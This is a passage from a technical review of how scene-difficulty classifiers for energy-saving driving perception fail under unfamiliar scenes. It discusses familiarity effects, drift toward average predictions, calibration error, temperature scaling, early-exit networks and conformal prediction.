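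New scenes are probably harder on average, because the detector has not trained on them either. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, compared detectors trained on KITTI and on BDD100K. On BDD100K images, the BDD100K-trained detector had a mean average precision of 0.499, and the KITTI-trained detector had 0.182. On KITTI images, the KITTI-trained detector had 0.377, and the BDD100K-trained detector had 0.259.

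Their results also give a rough idea of how many frames were hard. A predictor that ranks frames at random has an average precision about equal to the share of hard frames. Three predictors that ranked frames in an unfamiliar dataset almost at random had average precisions of 0.54, 0.64 and 0.82 in different tests. It is therefore reasonable to assume that about 60% of frames are hard after a change as large as a new dataset, although this study's threshold for "hard" differs from EneAD's level 4.

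This argument is about how many errors fall on each side, not how confident the classifier is in them. It also works in reverse, so if 60% of the new scenes are level 1, the classifier underestimates 20% and overestimates 55%.

### Misleading cues

A classifier learns whatever features tend to accompany each level in the training pictures. Xia and colleagues give good weather and light traffic as examples of what makes a scene simple, and in most collections these probably accompany good detection scores. They mislead the classifier when the difficulty comes from something else, such as an overturned lorry across a clear, sunlit motorway. A detector trained only on upright lorries may well miss it.

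Suppose a two-level classifier has learned only four features, each either 0 or 1, and combines them as follows:

$$z_{\text{easy}}=2\,(\text{daylight})+2\,(\text{light traffic}),\qquad z_{\text{hard}}=2\,(\text{darkness})+2\,(\text{dense traffic}).$$

| Scene with the overturned lorry | Easy logit | Hard logit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, light traffic | 4 | 0 | Easy, 98% |
| Night, light traffic | 2 | 2 | Undecided, 50% |
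| Night, dense traffic | 0 | 4 | Hard, 98% |

The numbers would be the same without the lorry. The answer in the last row is right only because the background is also hard. So when the rest of a scene looks easy, the classifier can confidently rate a scene with an unfamiliar hazard as easier than it is.

People also use cues such as weather and traffic when they describe what makes a scene hard. In *Hard Cases Detection in Motion Prediction by Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate from 1 to 10 how hard it is to predict the movements of road users. Their instructions suggest a low score for a straight road with few vehicles and a high score for dense traffic at a crossroads, bad weather or anything anomalous. An overturned lorry on an empty straight road fits both descriptions. GPT-4V was at least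 given an instruction about anomalies, whereas a classifier trained on difficulty levels has only its examples. If none of them contains an anomaly, the classifier can only use cues such as weather and traffic.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Networks that recognise objects tend to produce lower logits for a new kind of object than for a known one, so engineers can use a low maximum logit as a sign of novelty. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that this works mainly because familiar features are absent, and much less because the network detects anything new. For example, a network can learn to tell dogs from trains without learning to detect armrests. Its logits for a picture of a sofa are low because fur and carriages are missing. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, attributes this to supervised networks learning only the features they need to separate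 the known classes.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, then showed it pictures from all ten. On average, pictures from the known categories strongly activated about 10 of the network's features, compared with about 6 for pictures from the new categories.

They then studied which features were responsible, using a network trained on eight kinds of object. They blurred the object in each test picture but left the background sharp, which revealed the features that depended on the object. Next they gave the network 857 pictures of seven new kinds of object. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, the object-related features reduced that logit by 7.5 compared with a typical known picture. Features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 of this reduction. Features of this type also accounted for nearly all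 the variation in the novelty score across the other pictures.

The hypothesis led to three predictions, and the experiments supported all of them.

- The maximum logit should detect novelty better than a distance that takes all features into account, including ones irrelevant to the class. On the CIFAR-10 categories, its AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.597 for the distance. On a hard set of ImageNet categories, the figures were 0.732 and 0.515.
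- Hiding a known object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUC for telling known from new fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- Training on additional categories should help, because it produces more specific features. Adding 80 categories to a network that had to recognise 10 raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.886.

The first result depends partly on the encoder. Mukhoti and colleagues got good results from a distance-like measure after limiting how much each layer could stretch its input.

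The most important case for driving is a picture that contains both familiar and new objects, as almost every traffic scene does. Dietterich and Guyer point out that the familiar object activates the usual features and keeps the maximum logit high, so the new object goes undetected. They suggest running an object detector first and scoring each object separately, but a scene classifier that runs before the detector to save energy cannot do this. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) also warns that methods based only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of truly new features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently confuses new categories with the known ones they closely resemble.

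All of this evidence comes from networks that name objects, so applying it to difficulty levels is an inference. If a hazard activates none of the features that the classifier associates with difficulty, the rest of the image determines the level. Engineers could test this by inserting the same unfamiliar object into easy and hard scenes, then running both the detector and the classifier. If the detector misses the object in a sunny scene and the classifier still outputs level 1, the classifier is relying on the background.

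The result with 80 extra categories suggests a partial remedy, which is to train the encoder to recognise many kinds of animals, debris and damaged vehicles as well as difficulty levels. It would then have features for more of what might lie on a road, but it would still need some examples in which those things make a scene hard.

### Drift toward the training average

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often move toward one constant answer, the best one possible without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training labels. EneAD's four levels are equally common by design, so its constant answer is 25% for each.

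Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, using three kinds of loss. They tested the networks on shifted data such as blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and skin photographs from another country. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test data from the training data. Their measure was the average probability this classifier gave to the correct set, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The distance between the original networks' predictions and the constant answer shrank as the shift grew, and this trend was fairly consistent across datasets, losses and types of network.

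The likely mechanism resembles the one in the familiarity hypothesis. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker features in the later layers, so the output depended more on the network's biases, which are constants it adds regardless of input. On their own, these constants gave roughly the average answer. The same pattern appeared in small networks with layer normalisation, and EneAD's encoder also uses layer normalisation.

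Suppose a classifier with four equally common levels gives an ordinary sunny street 97% for level 1 and 1% for each of the others. If an unfamiliar version of the street moves the prediction halfway to the average, level 1 gets 61% and the others get 13% each. If it moves the prediction all the way, each level gets 25%. Drift toward an even average lowers confidence, so it cannot explain confident underestimates. It should make errors easier to catch if the system sets a minimum confidence.

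Without such a limit, drift can still cause underestimates. If the constant answer is 25.3% for level 1 and 24.9% for each of the other three levels, a system that picks the most probable level will treat every strongly shifted scene as level 1. If another training run produced a constant answer that slightly favoured level 4, the system would never underestimate these scenes.

An uneven training set is more dangerous than a balanced one. If 80% of the training images are easy, as in *Adaptive Feeding*, a classifier trained without correcting for the imbalance would drift toward giving unfamiliar scenes an 80% probability of being easy. For a hard scene, that prediction is wrong and fairly confident.

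#### Why confidence can also grow

Drift is compatible with the proof that a ReLU network becomes almost completely confident when its input is scaled up without limit, because the two results concern different changes to the input. Scaling keeps the pattern in a picture and strengthens it. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) also finds that simple ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin. Kang and colleagues instead mostly changed the style, content or quality of the inputs, which weakened the features the network had learned to use.

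The drift may also stop early on real pictures. When Hein and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on images from CIFAR-100's unfamiliar categories, its mean confidence fell only about a fifth of the way to 10%, the level that full drift would give. If the encoder cannot distinguish a new scene from a familiar one, there will be no drift.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the average. When they blurred photographs of faces, a network that estimates age drifted toward the average, but adding speckled noise raised its estimates instead, perhaps because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Similarly, a difficulty classifier that had learned to associate graininess with dark scenes could overestimate the difficulty of a grainy picture of an empty street at noon. None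 of the eight datasets contains difficulty labels for traffic scenes, so it is unclear how strongly a scene classifier would drift toward the average.

### Evidence for errors on the hard side

Many new scenes are easy. If a car's classifier was trained in a crowded city, the unfamiliar colours of an empty desert road could lead it to assign level 3, even though there is almost nothing for the detector to find.

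Rahman and colleagues provide the best evidence that new data can shift errors toward "hard". They trained a predictor to flag frames on which a detector's mean average precision would fall below a set limit. The table shows the predictor's results with the stronger of their two detectors.

| Training data | Test data | Hard frames flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 66.0% | 0.846 |
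| KITTI | BDD100K | 78.7% | 0.825 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 52.4% | 0.795 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 81.4% | 0.587 |

The predictor missed 34–48% of hard frames in familiar datasets but only 19–21% in unfamiliar ones. In the last row, however, it must have flagged most of the easy frames too. If $t$ is the share of hard frames flagged and $f$ the share of easy frames flagged, a predictor whose ROC curve has the usual arched shape satisfies

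$$\text{AUC}\ge\frac{1+t-f}{2}.$$

With an AUC of 0.587 and $t=0.814$, $f$ must be at least 64%. The predictor was cautious on the new dataset but poor at distinguishing hard frames from easy ones.

This predictor uses the detector's own features. Rahman and colleagues also tried features from a separate network trained to recognise places, which is closer to a scene classifier. With these features, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.82 on familiar datasets and 0.49 to 0.84 on new ones. Depending on the dataset and detector, scene features can work as well on new data as on familiar data, or no better than guessing.

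The same researchers later predicted a detector's performance on a five-level scale in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*. With one of their two detectors, the monitor chose the wrong level for 26–28% of ten-frame windows from datasets it had not been trained on. The published error sizes imply that nearly all of these mistakes were off by one level, but the paper does not report how many were underestimates. When the threshold allowed 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 88–95% of the windows where the detector did badly. This is good evidence that a monitor can recognise poor detection in new data. But the 5% rate was measured on the test data, and engineers would have to choose the threshold before the car reaches new conditions.

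In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) predicted what share of pedestrians a detector would find, using only image brightness, road type and whether the pedestrian was in the road. They measured the detector's results for each combination of these conditions on BDD100K and applied them to two other datasets. The predictions were too low for JAAD, a set of mostly daytime street videos from North America and Europe, and too high for Cityscapes, a set of fair-weather daytime images of German cities. Most of the errors were around 10 percentage points. Both datasets consist mainly of daytime images, so daylight alone does not explain why the errors went in opposite directions. Differences between the cameras may have contributed.

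The only direct evidence from a difficulty classifier is weaker. More of EneAD's flagged results were underestimates than overestimates, but the scenes were familiar and most results were not flagged. It is therefore plausible that a scene classifier will underestimate the difficulty of an otherwise easy scene that contains a strange hazard, but there is not enough evidence to say the same of new scenes in general.

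### Training that favours caution

EneAD trains its classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true level. This loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other levels. If a level 4 scene gets 10% for level 4 and 90% for level 3, the loss is 2.30. The loss is the same if the 90% goes to level 1, which is a far more dangerous error.

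Engineers can add a term for the expected cost of the answer:

$$\sum_j C(y,j)\,p_j,$$

where $C(y,j)$ is the cost of choosing level $j$ when the true level is $y$. Suppose each level too low costs 5 and each level too high costs 1. The first answer then has an expected cost of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, so training pushes much harder against the dangerous error.

Another option is to give hard scenes more weight. In the *Adaptive Feeding* example, counting each hard image five times changes the average answer from 80% easy to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.0) = 44% easy. Rahman and colleagues used equal numbers of hard and easy frames in training, which may be one reason their predictor flagged so many frames in new datasets.

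#### A cautious average answer

Kang and colleagues used drift to make a network more careful. Their network could name the object in a picture or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. They trained the network to predict the reward for each choice, and it chose the one with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class without looking at the picture earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. As the network's predictions drift toward these averages, abstaining becomes the choice with the highest predicted reward.

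In tests on four datasets, the network abstained more often as the shift grew, while an ordinary classifier never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the ordinary classifier did increasingly worse on shifted ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ordinary classifier had no rule for abstaining. With these rewards, it should abstain whenever its confidence $p$ is below 80%, because the expected reward for answering, $p-4(1-p)$, is then negative. Kang and colleagues also tested a classifier with such a rule, but they adjusted its confidence using the shifted data, which a deployed system would not have.

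The same method could work for difficulty levels if a network predicted the penalty for choosing each one. The table gives the average penalties when the four true levels are equally common.

| Level chosen | Average cost if both errors cost 1 per level | Average cost if underestimates cost 5 per level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When overestimates and underestimates carry equal penalties, a network whose predictions have drifted all the way to the average favours levels 2 and 3. With the higher penalty for underestimates, it favours level 4, so the system switches to its strongest setting without having to identify the scene as new. But this works only if the predictions drift. A sunny motorway with an overturned lorry still has the features of an easy scene, so the predicted penalty for level 1 may stay low.

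#### Thresholds and defaults

If a trained classifier treats the difficulty levels as an ordered scale, engineers can also make it more cautious by lowering a threshold. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* uses yes-or-no outputs with an adjustable threshold. With four levels, the outputs could be the probabilities that a scene is harder than level 1, harder than level 2 and harder than level 3. The chosen level is 1 plus the number of probabilities above the threshold. If the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 20%, a threshold of 50% gives level 1 and a threshold of 25% gives level 3. The lower threshold also raises the level of many familiar scenes, so the system saves less energy.

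As a cautious default, O'Brien and colleagues assumed that the detector would miss every pedestrian in combinations of brightness, road type and position that did not occur in their test data. Only 484 of the pedestrians in that data were in the road, compared with 11,169 elsewhere, so more of the combinations for pedestrians in the road were empty. On new selections of BDD100K images, the predictions for these pedestrians were always too pessimistic, mostly by 2 to 5 percentage points. Caution is worth an error of this size, but the default is easy to apply only because a table, unlike a neural network, shows which combinations are empty.

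## Calibration: whether confidence and error guarantees survive a change of scenes

A system that escalates when a scene's predicted probability of being hard exceeds a threshold relies on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a calibrated classifier gives each of 100 scenes a 10% probability of being hard, about 10 of them should be hard. Engineers can measure calibration on familiar scenes and often correct it there, but the usual corrections assume that later scenes resemble the ones used to fit them. Conformal prediction, which gives a mathematical limit on the error rate, depends on a similar assumption.

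### Expected calibration error

A classifier's confidence is calibrated if, among all scenes that get confidence $p$, a share $p$ of the answers is correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Engineers sort the test scenes into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

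where $n$ is the number of scenes and $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$. The table works through 1,000 invented test scenes.

| Confidence range | Scenes | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 90–100% | 600 | 97% | 95% | 2 points | 1.2 |

The last column adds up to 3.7 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.037. ECE does not show whether confidence was too high or too low. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus mean accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident classifier. Here the difference is 88.2% − 84.5%, or +3.7 points.

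The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns. Suppose a classifier gives 100 scenes 60% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 scenes 80% confidence and gets 60 right. The ECE is 0.20 if each group has its own bin, but zero if all 200 scenes share one bin, because mean confidence and accuracy are then both 70%.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If the four levels are equally common, a classifier that always outputs 25% for each has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes this classifier. It adds up the squared differences between each level's probability and the truth (1 for the true level, 0 for the others). The constant classifier scores 0.75, while one that is 97% confident and right 97% of the time scores about 0.06.

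### Rare scenes and the direction of errors

Suppose a classifier assigns 95% confidence to each of 10,000 scenes and gets 9,500 right, so its ECE is zero. Of the 100 scenes that show flooded roads, it gets only 10 right. It gets 9,490 of the other 9,900 right, or 95.9%. This slight excess over 95% fully offsets the failure on floods, so the ECE doesn't show it.

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski et al., 2025) describes calibration as always relative to a choice of groups. ECE groups scenes by confidence. The strictest version puts every scene in its own group, so the classifier would have to output the true probabilities for each one. Engineers can also group scenes by weather or road type, which would reveal the poor calibration on flooded roads in this example. But they need labelled scenes from a group to check its calibration, and they have none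 for an unseen scene type.

ECE also does not distinguish underestimates of a scene's difficulty from overestimates. Two classifiers that are both 90% confident and 90% accurate have an ECE of zero, even if one always errs towards level 4 and the other towards level 1. Only the second sends hard scenes to the setting meant for easy ones.

The probabilities of the levels the classifier did not choose matter too, because a cost-based threshold uses them to decide whether to escalate. Calibrated confidence places almost no limit on them. Kubaty and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, a classifier can have perfectly calibrated confidence and still assign a probability arbitrarily close to zero to a class that is sometimes correct.

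For ranked levels, engineers can instead test each of the probabilities that a scene is harder than level 1, level 2 or level 3. If the classifier gives 1,000 scenes a 2% probability of being harder than level 2, about 20 of them should be. If 80 are, the classifier understates that probability fourfold, even if its ECE is very low.

### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. It changes the classifier's confidence with a single number $T$, the temperature.

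1. Hold back a set of labelled scenes that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Divide every logit by $T$ before applying softmax.
3. Try different values of $T$ and keep the one that gives the smallest average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true level.
4. Use that $T$ for every later scene.

The dry suburban street from the first section had logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The table shows its probabilities at three temperatures.

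| $T$ | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 (no change) | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 45.5% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% |

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Neither changes how the levels rank by probability, so a system that acts only on the most probable level behaves as before. A system with a probability threshold may behave differently, since the combined probability of levels 3 and 4 rises from 12% to 27% at $T=2$.

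A temperature fitted to familiar scenes can't correct for lower accuracy on new ones. Suppose a two-level classifier's logits differ by 4 on familiar scenes, giving 98% confidence, but it is right only 88% of the time. A temperature of $T = 2$ halves the gap and lowers confidence to 88%, which matches the accuracy. If a new kind of scene produces the same gap of 4 but the classifier is right on only half of these scenes, the corrected confidence is still 88%, because the formula uses the same logits and the same $T$.

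If the classifier had two levels and were right on only 30% of the new scenes, no temperature could make its confidence accurate, because the more probable level always has a probability of at least 50%. With four levels, the minimum for the most probable level is 25%.

### Image classifiers under distribution shift

The early evidence comes from a large 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods by Ovadia and colleagues. They found that corrections applied after training fell short under distribution shift, while ensembles stayed better calibrated, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that calibration got worse even where the networks kept part of their accuracy.

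In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer image networks and three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and on 97 shifted versions of it. On familiar photographs, the newer networks were underconfident rather than overconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence implied. Temperature scaling worked very well on these photographs, cutting the ECE of ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, from 0.094 to 0.016.

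On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. The newer networks had been underconfident, so the shift cancelled out part of that error without making them better at judging unfamiliar images.

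That also suggests why temperature scaling can make calibration worse. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on all pictures, including shifted ones where it may already be high enough. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two heaviest levels of corruption.

A scene classifier may behave more like the older networks. EneAD's encoder belongs to the Swin family, and the Swin network in this study was one of the older ones; temperature scaling had little effect on it. Training on specialised data also removed the newer networks' advantage. When Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose with classification error for all of them. Training a scene classifier on a fairly small set of street images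 is similar.

Lehmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 fixed encoders, using satellite images. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and ECE was mostly below 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% under moderate cloud. Under the heaviest cloud it was 15%, and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Accuracy has to fall when full cloud cover hides the ground, but confidence did not fall with it, and almost every classifier became more overconfident as the corruption increased.

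Calibration on clean images was also a poor guide to choosing an encoder. The 16 encoders' ranking by clean ECE was almost uncorrelated with their ranking under moderate cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07). EneAD's encoder, Swin-T, was the best calibrated under moderate cloud, with an ECE of 0.09, but only average under motion blur.

None of the three remedies tested fully worked. Neither temperature scaling nor an ensemble of five classifiers sharing one encoder could counteract the decline. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Rejecting low-confidence answers did not help either, because so many wrong answers had high confidence.

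Methods designed for a particular kind of shift can do better. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), networks trained on photographs had an ECE above 0.55 on sketches, and a correction built for covariate shift often brought it below 0.15. An average gap of up to 15 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still too big for a system that escalates at a probability of 5%.

### Driving detectors

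Detectors have the same problem in traffic scenes. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) trained a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on nuScenes and fitted several calibration corrections on familiar scenes. It then tested the detectors on other familiar scenes and on scenes with ten kinds of simulated corruption, such as heavy rain and snow. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a detection's confidence and the share of detections at that confidence that matched a real object.

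| Correction | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, familiar | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for everything | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| A separate curve for each object class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Class curves adjusted for familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The curves come from isotonic regression, which maps each confidence score to a corrected one and never reverses their order. They still clearly help on corrupted scenes. But the lidar detector's error, 1.9 points on familiar scenes, is almost four times as large in bad weather.

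The last row uses a measure of how familiar each detection's features are. In the temperature version of this method, the correction for a detection is

$$T'=T\,\bigl(1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d)\bigr),$$

where $d$ compares the familiarity of its features with that of the calibration data, and $s$ and $\gamma$ control the size of the adjustment. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, $T'$ can never exceed $(1+\gamma)T$. This prevents wild corrections, but it also limits how much confidence the method can remove from a completely strange detection. In the table, adjusting for familiarity adds little to the class curves. It helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it reduced the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

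*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, notes that calibration error can go in either direction and can vary with an object's class, size and position in the image. It also notes that recalibrating is difficult without labels from the new conditions.

A detector's calibration can also look excellent while the detector fails. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

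| Detector | Detection score, clear day | Drop at night | ECE, clear day | ECE at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 54% | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 50% | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 63% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

At night, YOLO11m lost more than half of its detection score, but its expected calibration error (ECE) improved. A detector's ECE covers only the objects it reports, so missed pedestrians don't count. Suppose a detector reports 40 of the 100 pedestrians on a dark street, plus a few false alarms. If its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, its ECE is zero even though it missed 60 pedestrians.

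*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from two earlier studies. In one, distribution shift hurt a detector mainly by making it miss objects. In the other, recalibration improved a detector's confidence estimates in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Both studies set the score thresholds once on familiar data, which does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions. A driving system therefore cannot use its lightweight detector's calibrated scores as proof that a scene is easy.

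### Networks that stop once they are confident

Early-exit networks, like scene classifiers, use confidence to decide how much to compute. They have several classifiers (exits) at different depths. If the first exit's confidence is above a threshold, the network outputs that exit's answer and stops. Otherwise, it continues to the next exit. Overconfidence at an early exit therefore makes the network compute too little. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) gives this as the reason that poorly tuned thresholds lower accuracy.

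Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, reduced this overconfidence in two ways. They treated the weights of each exit's last layer as uncertain and averaged the predictions over many plausible values. They also averaged each exit's prediction with those of the earlier exits, giving more weight to exits that had used more computation. For example, suppose three exits with weights 1, 2 and 3 give the same class 60%, 70% and 95%. The combined confidence at the third is

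$$\frac{1\times0.60+2\times0.70+3\times0.95}{6}=0.81.$$

With a threshold of 90%, the original network would stop there, while the corrected one would continue.

On CIFAR-100, the changes cut the ECE of Meronen and colleagues' smallest network from 0.182 to 0.017 and raised its accuracy from 69.25% to 69.84% for the same average computation. The largest network's accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Part of the gain came from better decisions about when to stop, because accuracy also rose when they used the new stopping decisions with the old predictions. On ImageNet, the smallest network was already well calibrated, and the changes worsened its ECE from 0.019 to 0.052 and barely affected its accuracy.

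The gains in accuracy are small compared with the gains in calibration because, as Kubaty and colleagues explain, an exit's confidence estimates whether its own answer is right, but the decision to stop also depends on whether a later exit would do better. If no exit can classify a picture, calibrated confidence stays low and the network runs every exit without getting a right answer. When Kubaty and colleagues multiplied a calibrated network's temperatures by 0.3 to make it overconfident, it was more accurate than the calibrated version for the same computation.

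They then trained a small add-on to predict directly whether to stop. Stopping counts as correct if the current exit is right or all later exits are wrong. The table shows results for an early-exit network on CIFAR-100 at two computing budgets.

| Version | Mean ECE | Accuracy, 25% of full computation | Accuracy, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.02 | 71.9% | 75.3% |
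| Trained to predict when to stop | 0.15 | 73.3% | 75.7% |

For a scene classifier, this means that an accurate probability of level 4 does not show whether the strong setting will detect more than the low-energy one. Saving energy on a photograph that no exit can classify is sensible, but the same rule would be dangerous in a car. If no perception setting can find the road users in a scene, slowing down matters much more than saving energy.

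Fixed stopping thresholds have the same weakness as a fixed temperature. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) argue in *Beyond Greedy Exits* that thresholds set once on a validation set are not robust to distribution shift. Their method keeps adjusting the thresholds during use, without labels, using estimates of how certain and how reliable each prediction is. Feature collapse could make these estimates wrong too.

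### Conformal prediction for difficulty levels

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted level with a set of levels large enough to contain the true level at a chosen rate, such as 95%. It works with any classifier, even a poorly calibrated one.

1. Collect 999 labelled scenes that the classifier has not trained on.
2. For each scene, compute the score $s=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gave to the true level. A high score means that the classifier considered the truth unlikely.
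3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the limit $\hat q$.
4. For a new scene, output every level $k$ with $-\log p_k\le\hat q$.
5. Use the perception setting for the highest level in the set.

Suppose the limit is 2.3. Since $-\log 0.1=2.3$, the set contains every level with a probability of at least 10%.

| Probabilities for levels 1 to 4 | Set | Level used |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1 | 1 |
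| 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 40%, 25%, 20%, 15% | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

The last row resembles the case that EneAD's dropout rule accepts as level 1 if all ten passes agree. Here, the classifier's own uncertainty is enough to escalate the case.

The guarantee depends on the new scene being drawn in the same way as the 999 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the set contains the true level. In general, with $n$ scenes and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the limit is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

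If the system acts on the highest level in the set, this guarantee also limits underestimates. When the set contains the true level, the highest level in it is at least as high as the true one. The system therefore underestimates at most 5% of scenes on average, although it will overestimate many others.

However, the limit applies to all scenes together, and the errors may be concentrated in one group. If a quarter of the scenes are level 4 and they account for all the errors, the system underestimates 20% of level 4 scenes. Engineers can fix this by calculating a separate limit from 999 level 4 scenes and using it to decide whether level 4 belongs in the set. At least 95% of level 4 scenes of familiar kinds then get the strong setting. This requires many more labelled hard scenes, ideally from different drives.

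### How an unseen scene type breaks the guarantee

The counting argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 1,000 scenes were equally likely to come in any order. This holds if the scenes are drawn independently from the same mix of roads and weather, but not if some are of an unseen type, because those all come after calibration.

Suppose the classifier gives every flooded underpass 97% for level 1 and 1% for each other level, while the true level is 4. Each level given 1%, including the true one, has a score of $-\log 0.01=4.6$, which is above the limit of 2.3, so the prediction set contains only level 1. The system underestimates the level of every flooded underpass, despite its 95% guarantee.

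The overall error rate would hardly reveal a complete failure on flooded scenes. Suppose 2% of the scenes in use are flooded and the sets never contain the true level for them, while the 95% guarantee holds for the rest. The sets then contain the true level in 0.98 × 95% = 93.1% of all cases, a drop of less than two percentage points.

### The dual-threshold method

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) use two thresholds: the limit from conformal prediction and a second one above which the system abstains from answering. They choose the second threshold on the calibration data to maximize the share of bad predictions it rejects minus the share of good predictions it rejects. A system with difficulty levels could respond to an abstention by using level 4.

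The tests used CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ModelNet40 (a collection of three-dimensional object shapes), with simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur. The target was for 90% of the prediction sets to contain the true class. None of these datasets contains whole traffic scenes.

The method did not meet its target under all conditions. As motion blur increased on CIFAR-100, the share of sets containing the true class fell from 92.3% to 77.2%. In fog on ImageNet, it stayed between 90.0% and 91.1%. The sets grew on damaged images, from an average of 1.9 to 6.8 classes for CIFAR-100, but not always enough to meet the target.

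Abstentions increased too, from 27% to 58% under motion blur on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the system already abstained on about half the images under mild corruption and on up to 63.4% in rain. A car that escalated this often would save much less energy.

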